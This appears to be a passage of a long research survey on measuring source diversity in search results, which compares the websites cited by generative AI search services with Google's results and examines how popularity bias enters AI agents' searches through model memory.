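Ning and colleagues measured the overlap between an agent's successive searches with the Jaccard index:

J = number of sources in both sets / number of distinct sources in either

Two lists of ten that share five sources have an index of 5/15, or 0.33, although half of each list is in the other.

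The index is harder to interpret when the lists differ in length. If an AI answer cites four sites and all four are among Google's ten results, the index is only 0.4. The share of the AI's sites that Google also returned is 100%, while the share of Google's sites that the AI cited is 40%. "Overlap" in an audit could refer to any of these three measures.

A low index between two engines also needs a baseline, because some of the difference comes from variation between runs of the same engine. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches about two months later, the index between the two runs was 45% for Google's organic results and 18% for its AI Overviews, the written summaries above the list.

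### Variety within one list

A list of ten separate sites can still say one thing ten times. To measure variety of content, someone has to decide what the list ought to cover. For the homeowner with knotweed beside a stream, suppose there are three subtopics: how to apply weedkiller, the rules for using it near water, and whether the plant grows back. A search returns these five pages, with invented scores for how well each matches the query:

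| Place | Page | Match with query | Subtopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lifestyle magazine | 0.90 | Weedkiller |
| 2 | Garden centre | 0.88 | Weedkiller |
| 3 | News site | 0.85 | Weedkiller |
| 4 | Government page | 0.70 | Rules near water |
| 5 | University field trial | 0.65 | Regrowth |

Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, defined subtopic recall as the share of subtopics that the first K pages cover:

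subtopic recall at K = distinct subtopics in the first K pages / all subtopics

In this example, subtopic recall is 1/3 after the first page and still 1/3 after the third, then rises to 2/3 at the fourth and 1 at the fifth. The measure is easy to understand, but it depends on a list of subtopics that someone has to draw up, and Zhai and colleagues concede that the divisions are vague and subjective. For one of their test topics, uses of robots, the assessors found 35 subtopics. Someone who split "weedkiller" into spraying and injecting could get a different score for the same five pages.

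Maximal marginal relevance is a rule for building a varied list, which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed. At each step, the system picks the page d with the highest value of

λ × (match between d and the query) − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity between d and any page already picked)

Suppose the three weedkiller pages have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, every other pair has a similarity of 0.2, and λ is 0.5. The magazine still comes first. The garden centre then scores 0.44 − 0.45 = −0.01, while the government page scores 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 and takes second place. The field trial comes third, ahead of both remaining weedkiller pages. Setting λ to 1 restores the original order. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting with λ around 0.3 to survey a subject, then rewriting the query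 and raising λ to about 0.7 to focus. The rule needs no list of subtopics, but the similarity score may miss that two pages make the same point in different words.

Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, built variety into the standard score for ranked lists, called nDCG. Ordinary nDCG gives each page a value, reduces the value of pages lower down, adds everything up, and divides by the total for the best possible order. It gives the five pages above a perfect 1, because each covers one subtopic and so has the same value. The new version, α-nDCG, reduces the value of repeats:

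gain of page k = Σ (1 − α)^r

DCG = Σ (gain of page k) / log₂(k + 1)

The first sum runs over the subtopics on page k, and r is the number of earlier pages marked as covering the same subtopic. α is the probability that a page marked as covering a subtopic does cover it. If three earlier pages are marked, (1 − α)³ is the probability that none of them covers the subtopic and the reader still needs it.

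With α at 0.5, the five pages have gains of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 1. For a reader who stops after three pages, the total is 1 + 0.5/1.58 + 0.25/2 = 1.44. The best order, which maximal marginal relevance produced, gives 1 + 1/1.58 + 1/2 = 2.13. The score is the ratio of the two totals, 0.68. For a reader who finishes all five pages it is 0.92, so a repetitive order lowers the score less when more pages are read.

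Clarke and colleagues used the measure to test pseudo-relevance feedback, a technique that adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. The technique raised ordinary nDCG scores but did not measurably raise scores with α at 0.5. AI agents seem to do something similar when they reuse words from retrieved pages in later searches, so those searches may be better at finding relevant pages than new information.

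### Which pages can be found at all

The measures so far describe what an engine returned. Azzopardi and Vinay, in *Retrievability* (2008), started from the page and asked how easily searchers could reach it. The idea came from transport planning, where researchers count the jobs or shops within a certain distance of a home. *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, a companion paper posted online in 2024, compares a query to a bus route and the results to its stops. In its simplest form, the formula is

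r(d) = Σ o(q) × f(q, d)

The sum runs over all queries. The weight o(q) is how often people send query q, and f is 1 if page d is among the first c results and 0 otherwise. Another version replaces f with 1/rank^β, so a page's score declines gradually as it moves down the list.

Suppose 1,000 people search for how to get rid of knotweed, and a field trial ranks fourteenth in the results. Another 20 people search for stem injection beside streams, and the trial ranks eighth. If everyone reads ten results, the trial's retrievability, meaning the number of searches that lead someone to read it, is 20. If everyone reads twenty, it is 1,020. Agents could also raise it while still reading only ten results. If they turned 200 of the broad searches into the narrow one, it would rise from 20 to 220.

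Researchers often calculate the Gini index of these scores across a whole collection. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) does so with c set to 100 and each query weighted by the number of users who sent it. Pages that nobody can reach count as zeros, which avoids the problem in the twelve-site example. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) cites earlier work in which the same systems were generally least biased whether measured by the Gini index or by several other inequality indices. But calculating the Gini index this way requires a complete list of the pages and a realistic set of queries, and outside researchers have neither for the web.

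Retrievability also doesn't measure whether a page is useful. Azzopardi and Vinay point out that spam pages can score highly by appearing for many queries. *Findability* (2023) addresses this by counting only the queries for which a page is relevant.

Expected exposure goes further and compares pages that are equally relevant to the same question. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, argue that such pages should get equal attention on average. A ranking in a fixed order cannot do that, because one of them always comes first. An engine can if it varies the order:

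exposure of d = Σ (probability of the order) × γ^(rank of d − 1)

The sum runs over the possible orders, and γ is the chance that a reader goes on to the next result. If γ is 0.5, a fixed order gives two equally good pages exposures of 1 and 0.5. Swapping them half the time gives each the target exposure of 0.75. This reduces unfairness, measured as the sum of squared differences from the target, from 0.125 to 0. Two equally good pages, like those with 10 and 11 links in the earlier example, would then attract readers at the same rate.

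Evenness alone is a poor goal, since an engine could achieve it by ranking all web pages at random. Diaz and colleagues therefore split the measure into two parts, one for evenness and one for how much exposure goes to relevant pages. The measure's γ is the probability that a reader continues from one result to the next. For an agent that reads its whole list, γ is close to 1, so the order of results hardly affects their exposure.

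### What counts as one source

Researchers can measure source diversity by counting pages, domains or owners. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the two ordinary search engines returned an average of 10.3 pages per query from 7.3 domains. Counting domains can understate diversity, since a thousand Wikipedia articles on different subjects count as one domain, as do thousands of unrelated blogs that share a hosting company's address. It can also overstate diversity when one owner has many domains. Le Pochat and colleagues traced thousands of low-ranked domains ending in ".jobs" to a single organisation, DirectEmployers.

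Whether a study counts every result or only distinct domains can greatly change its findings. Kirsten and colleagues found 89% of the sites in Google's organic results on the Tranco list, whereas Zhang and colleagues could match only 51% of Google's domains. The two audits used different queries, but the counting method may explain much of the gap. A famous site that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times among results but only once among distinct domains. Most long-tail domains appear only once, so they make up a larger share when each domain is counted once.

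Diversity within each answer is different from diversity across all answers. Suppose one engine cites the same five sites in each of 100 answers, and another cites a single site per answer but a different one each time. The first has a Herfindahl index of 0.2 both within each answer and overall. The second has an index of 1 within each answer and 0.01 overall. The second engine spreads traffic much more widely, but each of its users sees only one source. Diaz and colleagues similarly measure exposure separately for each question, because an engine could otherwise give a page its fair share by showing it to people who asked about something else.

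Finally, different sites often carry the same content. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of US government web pages in which more than 17% were essentially duplicates of others. If the ten obscure sites in the Herfindahl example all reprinted one press release, counting them as a single source with half the citations would raise the index from 0.15 to 0.375 and erase most of the apparent gain in diversity. Even without copying, separate sites may add little new information. Kirsten and colleagues found that engines with very different sources covered a similar share of the main concepts for each query.

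### Reliability and viewpoint

None of these measures checks whether a page is accurate, and most ignore its point of view.

| Measure | What it misses about reliability | What it misses about viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tranco rank, share outside top k | Famous sites can be wrong and obscure ones right | Obscure sites may repeat the majority view |
| Gini, Herfindahl | Twelve equally cited sites may all be wrong | All twelve may agree |
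| Jaccard | Two engines may share the same false pages | Lists with no site in common may take the same side |
| Subtopic recall, α-nDCG | A false page on a subtopic still counts as covering it | Opposing views count only if an assessor lists them as subtopics |
| Maximal marginal relevance | A false claim can earn a page a higher place by being unusual | Different wording can pass for a different opinion |
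| Retrievability | Spam can score highly | Every page within reach may hold one view |
| Expected exposure | Two equally relevant pages may not be equally accurate | It gives opposing pages equal attention however strong their evidence |

Researchers therefore need a separate measure of reliability, which is hardest to get for long-tail sources. Zhang and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose reviewers rate news outlets for accuracy and political leaning. It had ratings for 29% of the domains ChatGPT cited and for at most 20% of those cited by any other engine, and it would have none for a source such as a county geologist's well records.

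### Measures for AI readers

Ordinary nDCG assumes a reader starts at the top and gradually loses interest. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) argues that this assumption doesn't fit when software puts all the retrieved passages into a model's prompt at once. It proposes a score that ignores order and measures how much of the available high-value evidence the first K passages capture. If only one excellent passage exists, retrieving it earns full marks for that question.

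*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) keeps a discount for position, but fits it to how well models actually answer. It also replaces human judgements of relevance with usefulness to the model, and subtracts for distraction. A passage without the answer is distracting to the extent that the model answers anyway instead of declining:

distraction = 1 − (probability that the model declines to answer)

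The two proposals suit different stages of an agent's work, because in Xiao and Yu's experiments order mattered mainly while agents were choosing which documents to open.

Neither score measures how well the documents work as a set. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of five documents that have a perfect nDCG even though they repeat one another, contain a factual error and leave out key information. Its method scores the whole set on nine qualities, including redundancy, conflict, completeness and authenticity (agreement with a known correct answer). Language models write detailed criteria for each question, and another model marks the documents from 0 to 4 on each.

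Jiang and colleagues tested twelve rerankers, which are models that reorder retrieved documents, and even the best scored less than half the maximum. Rerankers with higher scores also tended to lead to better answers, with a correlation of 0.92. This is good evidence that the score measures something useful, at least for questions with settled answers.

On unsettled questions, the same criteria could penalize a correct minority view. The score penalizes both repetition and contradiction, but Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that repetition can make a reader more confident in a claim, and contradiction may be the only sign that experts disagree. In 1984, a set of papers on stomach ulcers that included Marshall and Warren's would have lost marks for contradiction. If the reference answer had come from a textbook of the time, their paper would also have lost marks for authenticity.

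## Which websites AI search cites

Generative search services, such as ChatGPT with web search and Google's AI Overviews, answer questions in text with citations instead of a list of links. Since 2025, researchers have sent them tens of thousands of questions and compared the sites they cite with Google's organic results. Most of these services cite different pages from those Google lists, and somewhat less popular sites, although ChatGPT is often an exception. The differences in popularity are mostly small, and audits that counted in different ways have reached opposite conclusions.

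These audits all tested one-shot answers, recording the links in the reply to each question. Some services rewrite the question or send several queries internally, but none of the audits followed an agent that read its results and decided whether to search again. Most of the models also date from 2025, so the findings are only indirect evidence about today's agents.

### Beyond Google's first page

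In September 2025, Kirsten and colleagues sent 4,706 English queries to Google Search and five generative systems: AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of GPT-4o, one that always searched the web and one that could answer without searching. The queries included real Bing searches, questions people had asked ChatGPT, and questions about politics, science and products.

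On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from its top hundred. More than 40% of the individual pages they linked to were missing from the top hundred. This share is higher than for domains because Google may list one page of a site while the Overview links to another.

AI Overviews cited sites from further down the list, but these were not much more obscure: 38% of the sites in Google's results were among the thousand most popular, compared with 34% for AI Overviews. Perplexity cited the least popular sites, with a median Tranco rank of 5,647, compared with 2,352 for Google.

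One version of GPT-4o cited both more famous and more obscure sites than Google did. It rarely searched except for questions about products and US executive orders, so its figures mostly describe those two subjects.

To measure how much of each topic the answers covered, the researchers had a language model list the concepts that appeared in any system's output for a query, then check which ones each system mentioned. Google's results covered 78% of the concepts on average, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. The GPT-4o version that usually didn't search scored lowest, but it still covered 71%. This suggests that a model can cover most of a topic from memory, so the measure is a poor guide to what the sources added.

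The comparison also understates what Google offers, because it included only the titles and snippets of the results, not the pages they link to. Even so, on the queries where the systems agreed least, Google's median coverage was 67%, compared with 55% for AI Overviews. These queries were often ambiguous or incomplete, such as "when did Queen Elizabeth". Ten separate results can cover more of a query's possible meanings than a single answer, which tends to address only one.

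### More popular or less popular?

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 55,936 queries that were mostly about topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025. The sites ChatGPT cited had a median popularity rank of 713, about the same as Google's 746. The other five AI services cited less popular sites, with medians of 1,362 for Perplexity, 1,809 for Google's AI Mode, 2,507 for Grok, 3,805 for Gemini and 3,912 for Microsoft's Copilot. Bing's median was 2,412, so Perplexity and AI Mode still cited more popular sites than Bing did.

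For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7 and 8 December 2025. Across the 7,439 queries for which all three gave sources, sites in the top thousand supplied 37.8% of Google's results, 36.5% of AI Overviews' citations and 27.9% of Gemini's.

The gap was much wider for the source listed first, which came from a top-thousand site for 52.7% of queries on Google, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% on Gemini.

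Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about AI Overviews in *The Rise of AI Search*. Compared with ordinary results, AI Overviews linked significantly more often to the thousand most popular sites and significantly less often to the long tail. The researchers ran 11,372 English queries in 2024 and 2025, setting the location to each of 243 countries, and measured popularity with a list from the network company Cisco.

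| Audit | Date | Queries | AI systems | Popularity compared with organic results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Topics from July–August 2025 | 55,936, mostly on trending topics | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, AI Mode | Lower than Google's for all but ChatGPT |
| Kirsten and colleagues | September 2025 | 4,706 on mixed subjects | AI Overviews, Gemini, Perplexity, two versions of GPT-4o | Slightly lower for most systems; higher median for one version of GPT-4o |
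| Aral and colleagues | 2024 and 2025 | 11,372, from 243 countries | AI Overviews | Higher |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | 11,500, including shopping, debate and local queries | AI Overviews, Gemini | Slightly lower for AI Overviews, clearly lower for Gemini |

The share of top-thousand sites in AI Overviews was only four percentage points below Google's in one audit and about one point below in another. When the gaps are this small, the averaging method can reverse the result. Aral and colleagues calculated the share of popular sites within each answer and then averaged across answers, whereas Grossman and colleagues pooled all the links.

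Whether AI Overviews cite popular sites more than Google does can depend on how the share is calculated. Suppose one Overview answers a simple question with two links, both to sites in the top thousand, and another answers an open-ended question with thirty links, six of them to such sites. Averaging the two answers' shares, 100% and 20%, gives 60%, while pooling the links gives 8 out of 32, or 25%. If Google lists ten results for each question, four of them from the top thousand, its share is 40% by either method, which is below the Overviews' average share but above their pooled share.

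The number of links in real Overviews varies about this much. In the audit by Kirsten and colleagues, roughly a tenth of Overviews had one link or none, and roughly a tenth had 17 or more. The few with over 30 tended to answer open-ended questions, such as which jobs AI agents will replace.

Data in the supplement to *The Rise of AI Search* also fit this explanation. Across the whole collection, 23.3% of the domains in AI Overviews were outside Cisco's top million, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results. A typical Overview may therefore cite popular sites more heavily than ordinary Google results do, even though Overviews collectively draw slightly more of their domains from the long tail.

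The choice of questions also affects the results. Google's median rank was 746 in one audit and 2,352 in another, a difference almost as large as the gap between Google and Grok. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues asked mainly about entertainment, well-known people and sport, which famous sites cover heavily.

Results also go out of date quickly. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches about two months later, the average rank of the sites that the GPT-4o systems cited had changed by as much as 40,000 places for some groups of queries. The average rank of the sites Google cited changed least.

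A finding about one product can't be assumed to apply to another, even if both come from the same company or use the same company's models. Grossman and colleagues found that the source lists of Google's AI Overviews and Gemini had an average Jaccard index of 0.11, lower than the index between either of them and Google Search. Copilot uses OpenAI's models, but the sites it cited were much less popular than those ChatGPT cited.

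Google and Bing also overlap little with each other, so a low overlap with Google does not by itself show that AI search works in a new way. Grossman and colleagues also compared Google with Bing on 100 queries, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list. Google scored 0.14 with Bing, 0.23 with AI Overviews and 0.21 with Gemini, so switching from Google to Bing would change the sources at least as much as switching to either AI tool.

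### Sites that block AI

Gemini cites popular sites less often partly because some of them block Google-Extended, a control that lets a site refuse to have its content used to train Gemini or as a source in its answers. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers that Google and AI Overviews each returned for at least 20 queries, including the *New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. It also never cited Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, IMDb, Yelp or Tripadvisor. All of these sites block Google-Extended.

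Gemini and AI Overviews were still less likely than Google Search to cite popular sites after Grossman and colleagues accounted for blocking and subject matter, so blocking does not explain the whole difference. The difference was largest for sites ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, which have many visitors but aren't household names.

AI Overviews also cited the blocking sites less often than Google Search did, even though Google says Google-Extended does not affect Overviews. The audit doesn't establish why. An AI service can cite less popular sites simply because the popular ones block it.

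### A short head and a long tail

AI search services can cite a few sites heavily and thousands of others only once. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, an average of roughly 250 each, while 59.1% of the domains received only one.

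About 4,500 domains were cited only once. Together they received at most 17% of the citations, fewer than the top 25 domains. More than half of the citations went to the roughly 3,100 domains in between. The list of sites therefore looks extremely varied, but a reader who followed citations at random would keep landing on the same sites.

Part of the long tail comes from the small sample. If only one question concerns ocean chemistry, a specialist site on that subject is unlikely to be cited twice. The audit also did not compare these citations with ordinary search results, so it cannot show whether AI search has a longer tail than Google.

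Zhang and colleagues compared the domains cited in AI answers with those in ordinary search results. Of all the domains, 37% appeared only in AI answers, 38% in both, and the remaining quarter only in ordinary results. When an AI service cited a domain that also appeared in the ordinary results, its most common rank there was first (14.5% of the time on Google and 23.3% on Bing). An even spread over ten places would give 10%, so the top result had a modest advantage on Google and a larger one on Bing.

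Wikipedia is usually among the most cited sites, but its importance depends on what is counted. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took 11,000 queries that people had typed into Google and sent them to several systems, including Google Search, AI Overviews and GPT-4o mini with web search. Wikipedia appeared in Google Search's results for 81% of the queries and in GPT-4o mini's citations for 49%, which suggests GPT-4o mini used it less.

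Google lists nine or ten results, while GPT-4o mini cited a median of three sources, so a single Wikipedia link is about a tenth of Google's list and a third of GPT-4o mini's. Encyclopedias and other reference sites made up 27.3% of GPT-4o mini's citations and about 10% of Google's.

In the same audit, Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Google Search use many of the same major sites, but for different queries and through different pages. The 100 domains that AI Overviews cited most overlapped by 68% with the 100 that Google returned most. For individual queries, the pages in the two lists overlapped by only 18% on average.

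### Little-known subjects

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, found that AI services cited slightly more similar sets of websites for little-known subjects than for well-known ones. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, first with 1,000 requests to rank consumer products and services. The overlap between the domains each service cited and those in Google's top ten averaged 15.2% for Perplexity, 12.6% for Claude, 11.1% for Gemini and 4.0% for GPT-4o. For more than half of the requests, GPT-4o cited none of the domains in Google's top ten.

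They then compared 108 questions about famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, with 108 about more specialised ones, such as the coffee makers AeroPress and Chemex. For the specialised brands, overlap with Google was three to four percentage points higher for most systems, and the AI systems also overlapped slightly more with one another. The share of unique domains was 68.6%, compared with 74.2% for the famous brands. This is probably because fewer sites discuss specialised products, so every system has to use the same few reviews and discussion threads.

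The evidence for this is limited. AeroPress and Chemex are fairly well known, and the specialised questions often named a purpose, such as making coffee, so the extra detail may have caused some of the convergence. Chen and colleagues also did not report how popular the shared sites were, and a forum for coffee enthusiasts could appear in every system's answer and still have a small audience.

This is consistent with narrow queries reaching obscure pages, but it suggests that asking several AI services about a niche subject may not produce independent sets of sources.

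### Languages and owners

Services differ much more once Chinese ones are included. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten services in March 2026. Twenty domains supplied 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek but 70.8% on Wenxin, a service from the Chinese search company Baidu. The most-cited domain on ChatGPT was Wikipedia, with 3.2% of citations, while the most-cited on Wenxin was Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao, with 20.0%.

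Several services cited their owners' sites heavily. Baidu's sites received 24.4% of the citations on its service Wenxin, 13.7 times their share on the other services. ByteDance's sites received 25.9% on Doubao, 13.5 times their share elsewhere, and Tencent's received 14.2% on Yuanbao, 6.3 times their share elsewhere.

Google shows a milder version of this pattern. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited YouTube and other Google pages more often than Google's search results did. A company may have better access to material on its own platforms, so this is not necessarily deliberate favouritism.

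The language of the sources did not always match the language of the questions. About 96% of the sources Alibaba's Qwen cited had Chinese titles, so it seems to have answered many of the English questions from Chinese pages. ChatGPT's sources were 76% English, which suggests that it answered some of the Chinese questions from English pages. Perplexity's sources were split almost evenly between the two languages. DeepSeek and Kimi, both Chinese services, cited more English sources than Chinese ones.

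On average, the top-20 lists of any two services had a Jaccard index of only 0.20, and the overlap tended to be smaller between services in different languages. Chinese services rarely cited major English-language sites, except technical ones such as GitHub. If people discuss a subject mainly in one language, the choice of service could therefore determine whether an answer draws on that discussion.

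Location on its own seems to matter less. Kirsten and colleagues ran their English queries from the United States and Germany and found only minor differences. The audit of 243 countries also used only English queries, so it cannot show what AI Overviews cite in other languages.

### Types of source

AI services differ most clearly from Google in how often they cite social media and forums. Huang and colleagues sorted all the citations in their audit by type:

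| Type of source | GPT-4o mini with search | AI Overviews | Google's organic results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference | 27.3% | About 10% | About 10% |
| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |
| Government and institutions | About 7–9% | About 7–9% | About 7–9% |

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 300 queries about consumer electronics. Social sites made up 34% of Google's results, 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. Independent reviews and other media made up 65% of Claude's citations and 41% of Google's results. When the user wanted to buy something, all the AI systems cited companies' own sites much more often, and these sites made up 52–68% of their citations.

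AI agents that avoid forums miss some long-tail information. Many forums are full of errors, but they also contain first-hand knowledge that exists nowhere else, such as one owner's account of repairing a discontinued camera. An encyclopedia may be more reliable on average but not cover the subject at all.

AI Overviews cited forums but seem to have taken little from them. Huang and colleagues compared the statements in each Overview with the text of the pages it cited. Social and forum pages supported those statements much less than the other cited pages did. The method tends to give long pages higher scores, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a Reddit link under an answer is weak evidence that the answer reflects what people wrote on Reddit.

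Findings on government and educational sites depend on the questions asked. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were both significantly less likely than Google Search to cite these sites, whereas Huang and colleagues found similar shares of government and institutional sources in all three systems in the table. In the audit of politics, health and the environment, subjects on which governments publish a great deal, government sites received a third of the citations that went to the 25 most-cited domains.

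It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT has moved towards primary sources, such as original reports and official documents. Zhang and colleagues found that it cited the news agencies Reuters and AP more often than Google and Bing did, while the two search engines more often returned outlets such as CNN and *USA Today*. GPT-4o mini also cited both agencies regularly. The research agent built on GPT-5.6 Terra relied mostly on companies' own filings, but its only task was to compare two businesses. These results fit a move towards primary sources, but they come from different products answering different questions. Detecting a trend would require asking ChatGPT the same questions over a longer period.

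The AI systems also cited newer pages than Google did. For consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues found that the median age of cited pages was 62 to 90 days for three AI systems and 130 days for Google. For cars, it was 148 to 217 days for the AI systems and 493 days for Google. The 493-day figure is uncertain because they could find a date for only 44% of Google's car pages. If the difference is real, AI search may reduce one part of popularity bias, the disadvantage new pages face because they have had little time to collect links.

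### Reliability

Most comparisons of reliability use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Aral and colleagues could match about a fifth of domains to these ratings, and found that AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sources than ordinary search results did. Their "low credibility" group also included medium-rated sources, so the finding does not show that Overviews cited many conspiracy sites.

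For questions about members of Congress and their defeated opponents, Grossman and colleagues found that 10.6% of Google's rated sources had medium or low ratings, compared with 11.4% of the Overviews' and 15.0% of Gemini's. Low-rated sources were rare in all three, at 0.2% for Google and 0.6% for Gemini.

Zhang and colleagues compared average credibility scores, but the results depended largely on a few big sites. Wikipedia, which has a middling score, accounted for about a third of all rated citations. Bing had the best average mainly because 28% of its rated citations went to bing.com, which has a good score. An average like this mostly reflects how often each service cites a few famous sites and barely measures the quality of the long tail.

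Allaham and Diakopoulos examined the long tail more directly by running the text of the cited pages through an AI detector. It classified about 16% of the pages they could retrieve as AI-generated, with the share ranging from 7.3% of ChatGPT's sources to 27.8% of Copilot's. The true share may be higher, because the detector missed nearly a third of the test articles taken from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated.

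The 25 most-cited domains received almost a quarter of all citations but contained only 2.9% of the pages flagged as AI-generated, so AI-generated text was concentrated on less-cited sites. Some of the flagged pages may still be accurate. The researchers did not run the detector on Google's results, so they could not show whether AI search is worse than Google in this respect. Pages built specifically for AI systems to retrieve are a separate problem, and an AI detector cannot identify them.

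### Medical sources

In the most recent of these audits, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that pairs realistic health conversations with physicians' criteria for a good answer.

Google's AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. They cited 44.4% of the pages in the top five search results, and about 73% of their citations were to pages outside the top five. Commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline appeared more often in Overviews than in the top five, while academic and government sources, such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service, appeared less often.

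The pages in AI Overviews also scored lower on four of six credibility criteria. The criteria included whether a page names a qualified author, lists its references, gives dates and discloses funding. They measure openness more than accuracy, since a page can meet all of them and still be wrong. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Overviews, because it includes only Google's top five results but an average of 8.5 citations from Overviews. Google's sixth to tenth results might have scored lower too.

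About 9% of the Overviews cited nothing. The share was 17.6% for the types of question that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones. The Overviews without citations tended to answer longer questions, which may account for some of this. Aral and colleagues found a similar gap for Covid in 2025, with AI Overviews showing references for only half of the Covid queries they answered, compared with 92% of other queries.

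Even when an Overview cited a page, the page often didn't support the statement. Agnoli and colleagues checked this with software and, after correcting for its errors, estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements had support. For example, a parent whose child had bumped their head got advice to keep the child awake, which wasn't on any of the cited pages. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

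GPT-4.1 then marked the Overviews against the physicians' criteria. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For some questions, the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made such a claim. The published results do not include equivalent marks for Google's ordinary search results, so they do not show whether reading the top five pages would have served a patient better.

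The accuracy of an Overview was unrelated to how well its sources supported its statements. A model can give correct advice from memory and cite an irrelevant page, or it can faithfully repeat a page that is wrong.

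## Where popularity enters an agent's choices

Audits show which sites AI search cites, but not how it reached them. An agent that sends many narrow queries avoids some of the popularity bias in ranking, but it can reintroduce that bias when it comes up with names to search for, relies on software to match those names to pages, opens only some of the results, or favours some sites over others. Experiments that change one of these factors at a time show where well-known subjects and sites gain an advantage.

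### Memory

An agent writes its first query before it has read any sources, so the words come either from the user or from the model's training. A model asked about knotweed is likely to name glyphosate, the best-known weedkiller, before the sap-sucking insect that researchers have released against the plant, and a query that names glyphosate will mostly return pages about it.

In 2022, research groups led by Alex Mallen and Nikhil Kandpal found that language models were bad at answering questions about obscure subjects, and that larger models still struggled. Researchers usually took this to mean that the models had never stored the rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested that explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model could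 supply the missing piece. They then asked for the same fact in plain questions, without the passage.

The best models now store most rare facts but often fail to recall them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages. Letting the model reason before answering cut this gap from 21 percentage points to 12.5.

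Recall was also worse when a question reversed the order in which Wikipedia stated the fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. An agent often has to work in the harder order, since it starts with a description, such as a long trial of knotweed treatments, and needs the name of whoever ran it. These figures probably overstate how well the models recall obscure subjects, because even the least-read subjects in the test had a Wikipedia article, unlike a county geologist's well records.

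The errors are often omissions. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the reference facts for the least popular of three groups of subjects and 39% for the most popular, but the facts it gave were about equally accurate for both. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts with more than one recorded account. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one account, but 45–47% of the time they left others out. An agent that recalls one account of a disputed date may search only for that one.

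Popularity most likely enters an agent's choices through how often the training text mentions something. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could check this with the OLMo models because their developers publish all the training text. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then repeatedly asked the models which of two items was more popular. The ranking from the larger model's answers had a correlation of 0.80 with the counts.

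The overall correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the sample for each type contained only the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned names. A method that separated the two groups and then guessed the order within each would score 0.75. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.51 for the most-mentioned names and 0.31 for the least-mentioned. Mentions clearly matter, but they don't explain most of the ordering among the least-mentioned names.

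A model also doesn't necessarily recall facts about a well-known subject easily. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models did worse on towns' founding dates than the towns' prominence would predict. A town's name turns up in articles about weather, sport and trains, but its founding date typically appears once, in a section on history.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions with a choice of two scientists, and found that they erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. This was the case in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45–57% of those the models got wrong. The paper attributes the errors to associations between a particular person and a particular award, institution or field, which can override a detail in the question. A model may therefore favour glyphosate because its training text often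 links glyphosate with knotweed, rather than because glyphosate is famous.

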